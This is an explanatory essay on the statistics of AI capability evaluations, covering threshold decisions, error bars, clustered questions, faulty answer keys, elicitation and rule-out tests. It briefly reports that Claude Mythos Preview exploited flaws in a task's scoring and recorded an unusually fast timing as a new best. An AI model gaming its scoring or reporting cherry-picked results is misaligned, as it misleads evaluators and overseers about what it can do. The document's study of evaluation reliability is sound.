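# Uncertain margins and uncertain outcomes in AI evaluation

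## What is the difference between being unsure of a margin and being unsure of an outcome?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It usually yields a score on a scale with many possible values, but the decisions that follow are often yes or no, such as whether to release the model or whether to add a safeguard. Anyone who reads the score can therefore be unsure in two ways. Margin uncertainty is not knowing how far the model is from the threshold at which the decision changes. Outcome uncertainty is not knowing which of two or more discrete results holds or will follow, such as whether the model has crossed that threshold. A person can be very unsure of the margin and almost certain of the outcome, or the reverse.

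The same distinction applies to election polls, which estimate the size of a lead, although the winner takes office whatever its size. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the final polling averages for several US races with the preliminary counts of 4 November 2026. In the Texas governor's race, the average had Greg Abbott ahead by 2.3 points, but Gina Hinojosa led the count by 7.1, an error of 9.4 points. The error was also 9.4 points in Georgia's Senate race, where the average had Jon Ossoff ahead by 8.6 points and he led the count by 18. The average had the right leader in Georgia partly by luck, since an equal error in the other direction would have put Ossoff 0.8 points behind. In North Carolina's Senate race, Roy Cooper led the average by 11 points, so the error of 8.6 points could not have changed the winner in either direction.

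A forecaster who knew beforehand that these averages could miss by nine points would have been very unsure of Cooper's margin but fairly confident that he would win. Much the same was true of the election as a whole. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls got its direction right but generally understated the size of the Democrats' advantage. In a close race, by contrast, even a good estimate of the lead leaves the winner uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) notes that polls may never reliably call highly competitive contests, partly because the winning margin in many elections is smaller than a poll's typical sampling error.

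### A score and a line

Suppose a developer scores a new model from 0 to 100 on tasks that an intruder into a computer network would have to perform, and has committed to adding stricter safeguards before releasing any model that stands at 80 or above. Real developers make similar commitments in published safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and find that they differ substantially in where and how they set thresholds.

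The value 80 is the threshold, the point on the scale at which the decision or the required safeguard changes. The model's true level, which nobody observes, is the score it would get with unlimited, unbiased testing. A test score is the true level plus some error. This idea comes from classical test theory, developed early in the twentieth century for human examinations. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, argues that nearly all of them implicitly rely on this theory whenever they report a plain average over questions.

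The margin is the model's level minus the threshold, so it is positive above the threshold and negative below it. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimated score, or how much the scores would scatter if the developer repeated the test many times with fresh questions. It does not include errors that push every score the same way, such as those caused by poor prompting. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true level in 95% of repetitions. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

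### The crossing probability

What the developer needs for a yes-or-no decision is the crossing probability: the probability, given the evidence, that the true level is at or above the threshold. If the error is normal and there was no strong belief about the model beforehand, it is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the estimated margin and $\sigma$ its standard error. The symbol Φ stands for a share of the area under a bell curve. Start at the centre of the curve and move a given number of standard deviations to the right, or to the left if the number is negative; Φ is the share of the area that lies to the left of where you stop. At the centre it is one half. One standard deviation to the right it is 84%, and two to the left it is 2.3%.

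The formula is commonly used in metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM (2012), a guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on deciding whether an item meets a requirement, gives the example of a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. A test puts its bursting strength at 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6. The margin is 2.3 times the uncertainty. The probability that the container met the requirement depends only on this ratio, and here it is 99%. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, use the same expression for factory processes and describe the margin as the signal and the standard error as the noise.

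Here are four possible results for the developer's model, with the threshold at 80.

| Estimated score | Standard error | Estimated margin | 95% interval | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | −40 | 20 to 60 | about 0.003% |
| 70 | 5 | −10 | 60 to 80 | about 2% |
| 79.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 77.5 to 81.5 | about 31% |
| 80 | any | 0 | centred on 80 | 50% |

When the estimate is 40, the developer knows the margin only roughly, since it could easily be 25 points or 55, but there is almost no doubt that the model is below the threshold. (The figure of 0.003% is not reliable, because this far out a fault in the test is much more likely than anything the bell curve gives.) When the estimate is 79.5, the measurement is ten times as precise, but the developer does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Ranking the two results by standard error alone would treat the model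 at 79.5 as better understood, which is backwards for the decision. If the estimate is exactly 80, the probability that the model has crossed is 50% whether the standard error is 10 or 0.1.

The condition about prior belief matters most in close cases. Suppose that before the test, evaluators expected a level of about 70, give or take 5, from experience with similar models. If they combine that belief with the score of 79.5 using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the crossing probability falls from 31% to about 19%. At a score of 40, the same belief hardly matters because the probability is negligible with or without it.

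The effect of an extra point on the crossing probability also depends on how close the estimate is to the threshold of 80. With a standard error of 5, a rise in the estimate from 60 to 61 adds 0.004 of a percentage point, a rise from 70 to 71 adds 1.3 percentage points, and a rise from 79 to 80 adds 8. With a standard error of 1, that last rise adds 34. The slope at the threshold, in percentage points per point of score, is about 40 divided by the standard error. A more precise test therefore narrows the range of scores in which the outcome is in doubt, but within that range small differences in score change the crossing probability more.

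People are poor at converting between a margin and a chance of winning. In *High Chances and Close Margins*, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018) showed participants one form of a forecast and asked them for the other. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, people who saw Hillary Clinton's predicted vote share, 52.7% on average, guessed that the forecaster gave her a 59% chance of winning, when the forecaster's figure was 74%. People who saw the chance made the opposite mistake and imagined too large a lead. Election forecasts rest on debatable models, so the researchers repeated the test with a jar of 99 red and green marbles, where both figures can be calculated exactly. If 12 of 20 draws are red, the expected surplus of red marbles is 18 and the chance of a red majority is 81%. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and still erred in the same directions in all four versions. They were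 online volunteers, not evaluators of AI systems. Still, readers of a report that a model stands "ten points below the line, with a standard error of five" may well overestimate its chance of being above the line, which is 2%.

### When more testing does not settle it

The obvious way to settle an open outcome is to collect more data, and *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) gives a real example of how far that helps. It tested 28 models on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and for whom. Here the line is the accuracy a model should reach, so crossing it is good. A model passes if its whole 95% interval lies above the line and fails if the whole interval lies below. If the interval straddles the line, there is no verdict, and the rule is to add more questions.

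The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes the 95% pass line, so there was no verdict. Epstein had raised the line from 90% after seeing earlier results, but the interval includes 90% as well. The normal approximation gives a probability of about 15% that the model's true accuracy is above 95%. That figure is rough because errors are lopsided this close to 100%. An exact calculation from the 127 correct answers, treating every accuracy level as equally likely beforehand, gives about 9%. Epstein calculates that if just two of the answers marked correct rested on faulty answer keys, the whole interval would drop below 95% and the model would fail.

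Epstein estimates that if the score held at 92.7%, about 350 questions would be enough to establish that the model is below the 95% line. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many questions. By the same arithmetic, a model scoring 94% would require about 1,800 questions, and one scoring 94.9% about 180,000.

At the line itself no number is enough. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove this for an index that manufacturers use to approve production processes. The index compares the distance between a process's average and its nearest tolerance limit with the natural spread of the output, and a common rule approves any process whose estimated index is 1.33 or more. With $n$ measurements, a true index $C$, a threshold $C_0$ and a constant $\sigma_C$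 for the spread of the estimate, the probability of approval approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(C - C_0)}{\sigma_C}\right)$$

This calculation starts from the true level and predicts where the estimate will fall, which is the reverse of the crossing probability. When $C$ equals $C_0$, the numerator is zero for every $n$, so the probability of approval is 50% however many parts the factory measures. Away from the threshold, extra measurements help because the range of true values in which the decision is unstable shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But that range is wide at the sample sizes that factories use. With 32 measurements, a process within 0.05 of the threshold gets the wrong verdict more than 30% of the time.

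Jiang and Yang also measured how often this matters, using 880 real dimensions of manufactured parts with 32 measurements each. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict flipped. It never flipped for the median dimension. It flipped in more than a fifth of the resamples for 7.8% of the dimensions, and in more than three tenths for 4.8%. Most verdicts were stable, and the unstable ones were close to 1.33.

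Enough data can, in principle, nearly always settle an outcome that looks like a coin toss, because a true value on a continuous scale is rarely exactly at the threshold. But a developer with a release date and a few hundred test questions may have to act before the outcome is settled.

### What a pass or fail verdict leaves out

Cutting a scale in two discards information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, report that splitting a measurement at its median reduces a study's statistical power as much as throwing away a third of its data. One model of outcomes in a liver disease explained 31% more of the variation between patients when the level of bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) was kept as a number than when it was split at the median. Altman and Royston also point out that a cut makes very similar patients just on either side of it look very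 different, and hides the variation within each group.

Both faults also occur in AI evaluation. With the threshold at 80, models scoring 79.5 and 80.5 get opposite labels, while models scoring 80.5 and 99 get the same one. If a developer publishes only "below the threshold" for successive models scoring 45, 60 and 79, outsiders can't see that scores are rising and will be surprised when the next model crosses the threshold.

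Evaluations can still use thresholds. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, notes that categories are needed for making decisions but not for statistical analysis. Information is lost when the category replaces the score. If a developer publishes the score and its standard error with the verdict, readers can work out the crossing probability for this threshold or any other.

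### How far, which side, and what then

Discussions of evaluations tend to merge three questions: how far the model is from the threshold, which side it is on, and what happens if it has crossed. For example, "It scored 79.5, so it is nearly dangerous" is a conclusion about harm based only on distance. "It stayed below the threshold, so it is safe" is also a conclusion about harm, but it is based on which side the model is on, which may itself be uncertain.

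Most of the inputs needed to estimate consequences are not in the score. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm of each route of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm of a success. They then scale the result by how widely the developer makes the model available. Two models with the same score, judged against the same threshold, could therefore have very different expected harm if one developer sells access to vetted customers and the other publishes the model for anyone to copy. The standard error of the score does not reflect this difference. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for success rates, attack volumes and release conditions as illustrative assumptions, and they rate the evidence on release conditions as the weakest.

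Developers' policies relate the two questions differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do, such as automating an operation from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's concerns whether a model would help with high-impact attacks enough to bring "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can therefore meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues note. A developer can at least try to settle which side of a capability threshold a model is on by testing it more. For a harm threshold, the developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, which further testing of the model can't establish.

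## How uncertain is an evaluation score?

More testing helps to settle which side of a capability threshold a model is on only if it removes the errors in the score. It does remove random error, which pushes a score up on one occasion and down on another. It does not remove bias, which pushes every score the same way, because a longer test with the same fault has the same bias. If the standard error is $\sigma$ and the bias is $b$, the typical size of the total error is

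$$\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the developer with a threshold of 80 has a model whose true level is 83, but clumsy prompting takes 10 points off every score. The developer can expect a score of about 73. With a standard error of 4, that score gives a crossing probability of 4%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error to 2, and the crossing probability falls to 0.02%. The typical total error falls only from 10.8 points to 10.2, but the developer is now almost certain that the model is below the threshold, when it has in fact crossed it.

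### The questions and the run

Developers seldom published standard errors when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate them. Miller treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 questions and 2 points with 400. To get the standard error of 1 point in the earlier example, where the score was 79.5%, a developer would need about 1,630 questions.

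An evaluation does not always need to measure how a model would do on questions outside the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test covers a published list of facts that every driver must know. A developer worried about attacks on computer networks needs generalized accuracy, because attackers won't keep to the tasks in the test.

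A model may also answer the same question differently if asked again, because language models choose their words partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it) and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

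Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and in theory a setting of zero removes the randomness. In practice, the runs at zero varied about as much as the others, because the computers that serve a model introduce small differences. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, which is partly why Miller had warned against doing it to get a steadier score. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

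A standard error calculated from one answer per question covers both the choice of questions and the randomness between runs. For DeepSWE-preview, which scored 31.4%, it is 2.1 points. The standard deviation across ten runs was only 1.0 point. Every run uses the same questions, so this spread doesn't show how much the score would change with different ones. A developer who reported it as the error bar would understate the error by about half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that leading evaluations make this mistake.

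Repeating each question does help a little. Let $x$ be the model's chance of getting a question right, which varies from question to question, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of its answers to question $i$. If the model answers each question $K$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Only the last term shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Using four cuts it by half, and using more can never cut it by more than two thirds.

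Repetition is more useful for comparing two models. Developers often make such comparisons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice at the leading companies, describes checking whether a new model scores below one that the developer already considers safe. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduces that to 8 points, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both models, so much of the chance variation from the choice of problems cancels out. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. A developer can't reduce uncertainty in the same way when comparing a model with a fixed threshold, because a threshold has no answers to pair with the model's.

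### Questions that share a source

The basic formula assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Many tests break that assumption by asking several questions about one passage of text, or setting several tasks in one software project. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get all of its questions wrong. With Miller's correction for such clusters, the standard error becomes, in a large test,

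$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

$D_c$ is the sum of the differences between the score on each question in a cluster and the test's average score. When a model gets a whole cluster right or wrong, the differences all have the same sign, so $D_c$ is far from zero and the standard error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the differences partly cancel and the standard error is close to the uncorrected one.

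The effect can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, from 0.44 to 1.34. By that measure, the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a formula for predicting the damage before the evaluation takes place. If a test has $V$ questions from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between questions from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of

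$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

Qiu applied it to school arithmetic problems generated from templates, with many versions of each. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points over repeated draws. With ten versions each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval did not widen, and it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, which multiplies the standard error by 2.8, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

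Software tasks from the same project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu puts the correlation at about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. But with so few sources, a developer can't correct the error bar using the same results. Qiu tried resampling whole sources, a method similar to Miller's. The resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single software project, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. When Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results, the intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. Tests of dangerous capabilities that set many tasks in a handful of simulated networks or laboratories probably have the same problem.

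### Small tests

Even with independent questions, the formula for the standard error fails when there are few of them. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out what happens when a model gets every question right. Then $p(1-p)$ is zero, the standard error is zero, and the interval has no width, as though 20 correct answers had proved the model perfect. (The same thing happens when a model fails every question, the more important case for dangerous capabilities.)

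The same fault affects less extreme scores, but more mildly. The formula uses the observed score in place of the true level, so if luck pushes a score towards 0% or 100%, the error bar shrinks when it should grow. In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true level only 92.5% of the time, a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5%.

They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true level within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that level instead of from the observed score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every true level as equally likely, then updates on the answers. Both are easy to calculate, and a developer with fewer than a few hundred questions has little reason to use anything else.

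NIST's researchers analyse many AI models together to get more information from limited data. They use generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences, to estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. With results from 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than a plain average did, but it needs more assumptions about the questions.

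The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. They were more consistent when repeating the same table problem than the same fallacy problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to another. Extra runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the fallacies score more, while extra questions would reduce it more in the tables score.

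### Wrong keys and faulty graders

A wrong answer key causes bias because every run marks the same right answer wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this bias. It checked the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, and compared eight leading models on the original and revised versions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions with faults.

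Such errors may lower strong models' scores most, because a larger share of a strong model's remaining "mistakes" can be right answers that the key marks wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, the best of 103 models scored 62.5% with the original labels and 70.5% when the researchers also accepted corrected ones. About half of its errors had been on images for which the key had no correct answer. Errors in the key can also raise a model's score. When the researchers accepted only labels for things actually in the picture, 26% of the original errors became successes, but 13% of the original successes became errors.

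The ranking of the 103 models changed much less than their scores did. This is reassuring for comparing models, but it helps little in deciding whether a model meets a threshold, because a fault that lowers every score by the same amount can put a model below the threshold without changing the ranking.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that these faults tend to last, because publishers rarely revisit their labels after release and the makers of later benchmarks copy the errors along with the questions. The paper used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the others.

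Grading errors also affect scores. Epstein's AusClinBench, the test of Australian clinical rules, requires an answer to match the key exactly, and an early version marked "the entire limb" wrong because the key read "entire_limb". Epstein changed nine questions with this kind of fault so that models choose the answer from a list, and every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the rise may have come from the lists, which make a question easier.

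When answers vary too much for exact matching, evaluators often use another language model as the grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

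### Contamination, and what the test leaves out

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test or something very like it. This can raise scores, because the model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, but it is hard to tell by how much. When *BenchMarker* (2026) removed questions it had flagged as contaminated from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the ranking of ten models did not change, though contamination could still have raised every model's score. Removing badly written questions moved some models by up to two places.

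AusClinBench has 30 public questions and 112 that Epstein keeps private. On average, the models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions, so publishing those questions did not obviously raise scores. The public questions may be harder, and Epstein does not count the comparison as a test of contamination.

Even a clean test with a perfect answer key can measure the wrong thing. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether the tasks represent the capability that the threshold is about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, which have a model break into a practice system to find hidden text but cover only part of what a real attack involves. Tests of isolated tasks also leave out obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials, so a high score can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A test can also understate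 the danger, since a model that fails at inventing new biological threats might still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

AusClinBench shows how much the choice of task can matter. Its main score comes from questions that models answer without any sources. In July 2026, Epstein also let ten models search the web, and all ten improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Across all 28 models, supplying the text of the relevant rule raised scores by up to 36 points. A doctor's software may or may not look up the rule, and the interval around the main score can't be used to tell which.

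### Why a danger score is closer to a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, training and compute. Poor elicitation biases scores downwards, sometimes by far more than the standard error. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. The standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point with each. Someone who saw only the lower score and its small error bar would not have known that the model could solve almost twice as many tasks.

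Allowing more attempts has a similar effect. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on the first try with its usual scaffold, and 52.9% within five tries. An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked can keep trying, so for some threats the single-attempt score is the wrong one to compare with a threshold.

In Anthropic's kernel task, the scaffold determined whether the score passed each of two thresholds. The model has to speed up a small program that runs on an AI chip, and the score is the best speed-up it achieves. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives these results for that model and two earlier ones.

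| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up | 200× line | 300× line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | standard | 252× | above | below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 190× | below | below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | experimental | 427× | above | above |
| Claude Mythos Preview | standard | 399× | above | above |

With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 looked slightly worse than its predecessor and fell just short of the lower line. With the experimental scaffold, it passed both lines easily. Hundreds more runs with the standard scaffold might have raised its best score a little, but would not have shown what the model could do with different software around it. The consequences were small. Recent models had already passed most of the lines in the set, so Anthropic did not use these results to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated research.

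A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under some conditions. A failure leaves open whether the model would have succeeded with better tools or prompts. A score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate, and evidence that a model is below a threshold is weaker than equally precise evidence that it is above it. The bound can also rise after a release because outsiders often find better techniques within months, so the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a buffer or put an expiry date on their results.

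Contamination and cheating can inflate a score, so it is not a strict lower bound on a model's capability. In this set of tasks, for instance, Anthropic had to exclude runs in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited flaws in the scoring. Elicitation can also inflate a score if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score.

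When a developer has few questions, reserving some of them for the final score reduces bias but increases random error. For example, keeping 50 of 200 questions for the final score doubles the standard error, from 2.8 points to 5.7 at a score of 80%.

### AusClinBench, and the luck of the leader

Most of these errors affect the AusClinBench result, where GPT-6 Astra Pro's score of 92.7% (127 of 137) did not settle whether the model was above or below 95%. The basic formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from 88.3% to 97.1%. Epstein's interval, from 87.1% to 96.0%, is a Wilson interval, which extends further below the score than above it because a score this close to 100% is more likely to be far too high than far too low. A test of this size makes it much harder to show that a model is above 95% than below it, since the model would need 136 or 137 correct answers for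 its whole interval to be above 95%.

Wrong keys matter a great deal when a result is this close to the line. Until late October 2026, the key to a question on preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever followed a 2017 review, although the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule. Correcting it raised the leader's score from 126 right answers to 127. If the model kept scoring at its old rate, it would have taken about 205 questions to put its whole interval below 95%. At the new rate, it would take about 350. Before the correction, one more wrong key among the leader's right answers would have changed the verdict to failure, whereas now it would take two. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and independent reviewers have not yet checked them.

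The interval is calculated from one answer per question, so by Miller's arithmetic it already allows for independent chance in the answers, and Epstein is too pessimistic in saying that it leaves out variation between runs. It does leave out anything that shifts a whole run, such as a change in how a company serves the model. In the only repeat run, which used a different model, 2.8% of the answers changed. At that rate, about four of the leader's 137 answers would change between runs, most likely with some becoming correct and others incorrect. A net loss of two correct answers would be enough for a verdict of failure.

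The score also depends on the mix of questions. The leading model got 19 of 24 questions right on medicines that need special approval for a subsidy, and 108 of 113 on everything else. If Epstein had written twice as many subsidy questions and the model had got the same share right, its score would have been 90.7%.

Epstein's rule applies to whichever model scores highest, and the highest of many noisy scores is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. If all 28 models had the same true accuracy and independent errors of 2.2 points, the top score would be about 4.5 points too high on average. Here the effect is much smaller, because only GPT-6 Astra, at 92.0%, is close to the leader. When two models are equally accurate, the higher of their scores is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, or just over a point. The effect is smaller still if they tend to miss the same questions,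 as two models from one company probably do. The chance that the leader's true accuracy is above 95% is therefore probably a little lower than the roughly 9% calculated from its answers alone.

Adding questions until the result is conclusive introduces another kind of selection. Each additional check of the data is another chance for the interval to exclude the threshold by luck, and Epstein's rule sets no maximum number of questions.

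Whether taking the best result is a mistake depends on what varies between attempts. In the kernel task, a faster program is a real achievement even if it took many tries, and the developer can keep it. But reporting the fastest of many measurements of one program makes it look faster than it usually is. Claude Mythos Preview did roughly this in another optimisation job when it repeatedly reran identical code and recorded an unusually fast reading of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical reading was about 7.58.

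### What a published error bar covers

Error bars typically come from the basic formula for independent questions or from the spread between repeated runs. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models used the basic formula even for reading tests with many questions per passage, and Miller thinks those error bars are probably too narrow. The kernel scores have no error bars.

| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | Do more questions help? | In a typical error bar? |
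|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | either way | yes | yes, unless it shows only the spread between runs |
| Chance in the answers | either way | yes, and so do more runs | yes |
| Questions that share a source | either way | only if they come from new sources | rarely |
| Wrong keys and graders | often down for strong models | no | no |
| Contamination | up | only if they are unseen | no |
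| Weak elicitation | down | no | no |
| Gap between task and capability | either way | only if they test something new | no |
| Picking the best of many scores | up | yes, by reducing the noise | no |

Evaluators can estimate several of the missing items separately by having experts check a random sample of the answer keys, comparing scores on public and private questions, and reporting results from more than one scaffold. Anthropic reported results from more than one scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap between 190× and 427× was a better guide to the uncertainty than any interval around 190× could have been.

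## When do failed attempts show that a capability is absent?

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability by giving it 60 attempts at breaking into a practice network, and every attempt fails. If the developer concludes that the model lacks the capability, the test is a rule-out evaluation. The failures can show that the chance of success is probably below some value, which the developer can calculate. They can't show that the chance is zero, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would fail all 60 about 94% of the time.

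### The upper bound from zero successes

Let $p$ be the model's true success rate under the conditions of the test. Each attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all $n$ fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that survives:

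$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 failures, this upper bound is 4.9%. A quick approximation is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A developer can also start from a threshold $p_0$ and work out how many clean trials would exclude it. Excluding 5% takes 59, excluding 1% takes 299 and excluding 0.1% takes 2,995. If $k$ of the trials succeed, the developer can still conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$ as long as a model at $p_0$ would rarely do so badly:

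$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i} \le 0.05$$

Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more takes 299 trials if none succeed, 473 if one succeeds, and 628 if two succeed. The number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed success rate approaches the threshold, as *CORE-RL* (2026) notes for software trained by trial and error.

The crossing probability also depends on what the developer believed beforehand, so it is not the same as the 5% in this test. If the developer initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the crossing probability after $n$ failures is $(1-p_0)^{n+1}$. After 60 failures, it is 4% for a threshold of 5%, but 54% for a threshold of 1%, so whether the rate crosses the lower threshold remains very uncertain.

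### How often would a harmless model pass?

The 5% convention limits false passes, in which the test clears a model that has crossed the threshold. It does not limit false alarms, in which the test fails to clear a model that is below the threshold. The chance that such a model passes is the test's power, which depends on how far below the threshold the model is. The following two tests both exclude a success rate of 1%.

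| True success rate | Passes with 0 successes in 299 trials | Passes with up to 12 successes in 1,940 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 82% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The short test is adequate if the model can't do the task at all. If the model succeeds on average once in 200 attempts, the short test will usually fail to show that its success rate is below the threshold, even though the rate is well below it.

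A test can also have too few trials to exclude the threshold, even if every attempt fails. Sixty trials have no power against a threshold of 1%, because even sixty failures leave success rates up to 4.9% open. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for this problem in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A developer could dispute those thresholds because they are implied and not stated, but would then have to say what success rate the evaluation was meant to exclude.

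### Stopping early, and testing many capabilities

A sequential test allows a check after every trial without the extra chances of a lucky result that Epstein's rule for AusClinBench allows. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific rates, such as the threshold of 1% and a safe rate of 0.5%. After each trial, the developer divides the probability of the results so far at the safe rate by their probability at the threshold. This ratio starts at 1, rises by about half a percent with each failure, and halves with each success.

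If the true rate is 1%, the next trial leaves the ratio unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore stop testing and clear the model if the ratio reaches 20. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes the general family of tests that keep a running measure of evidence like this one.

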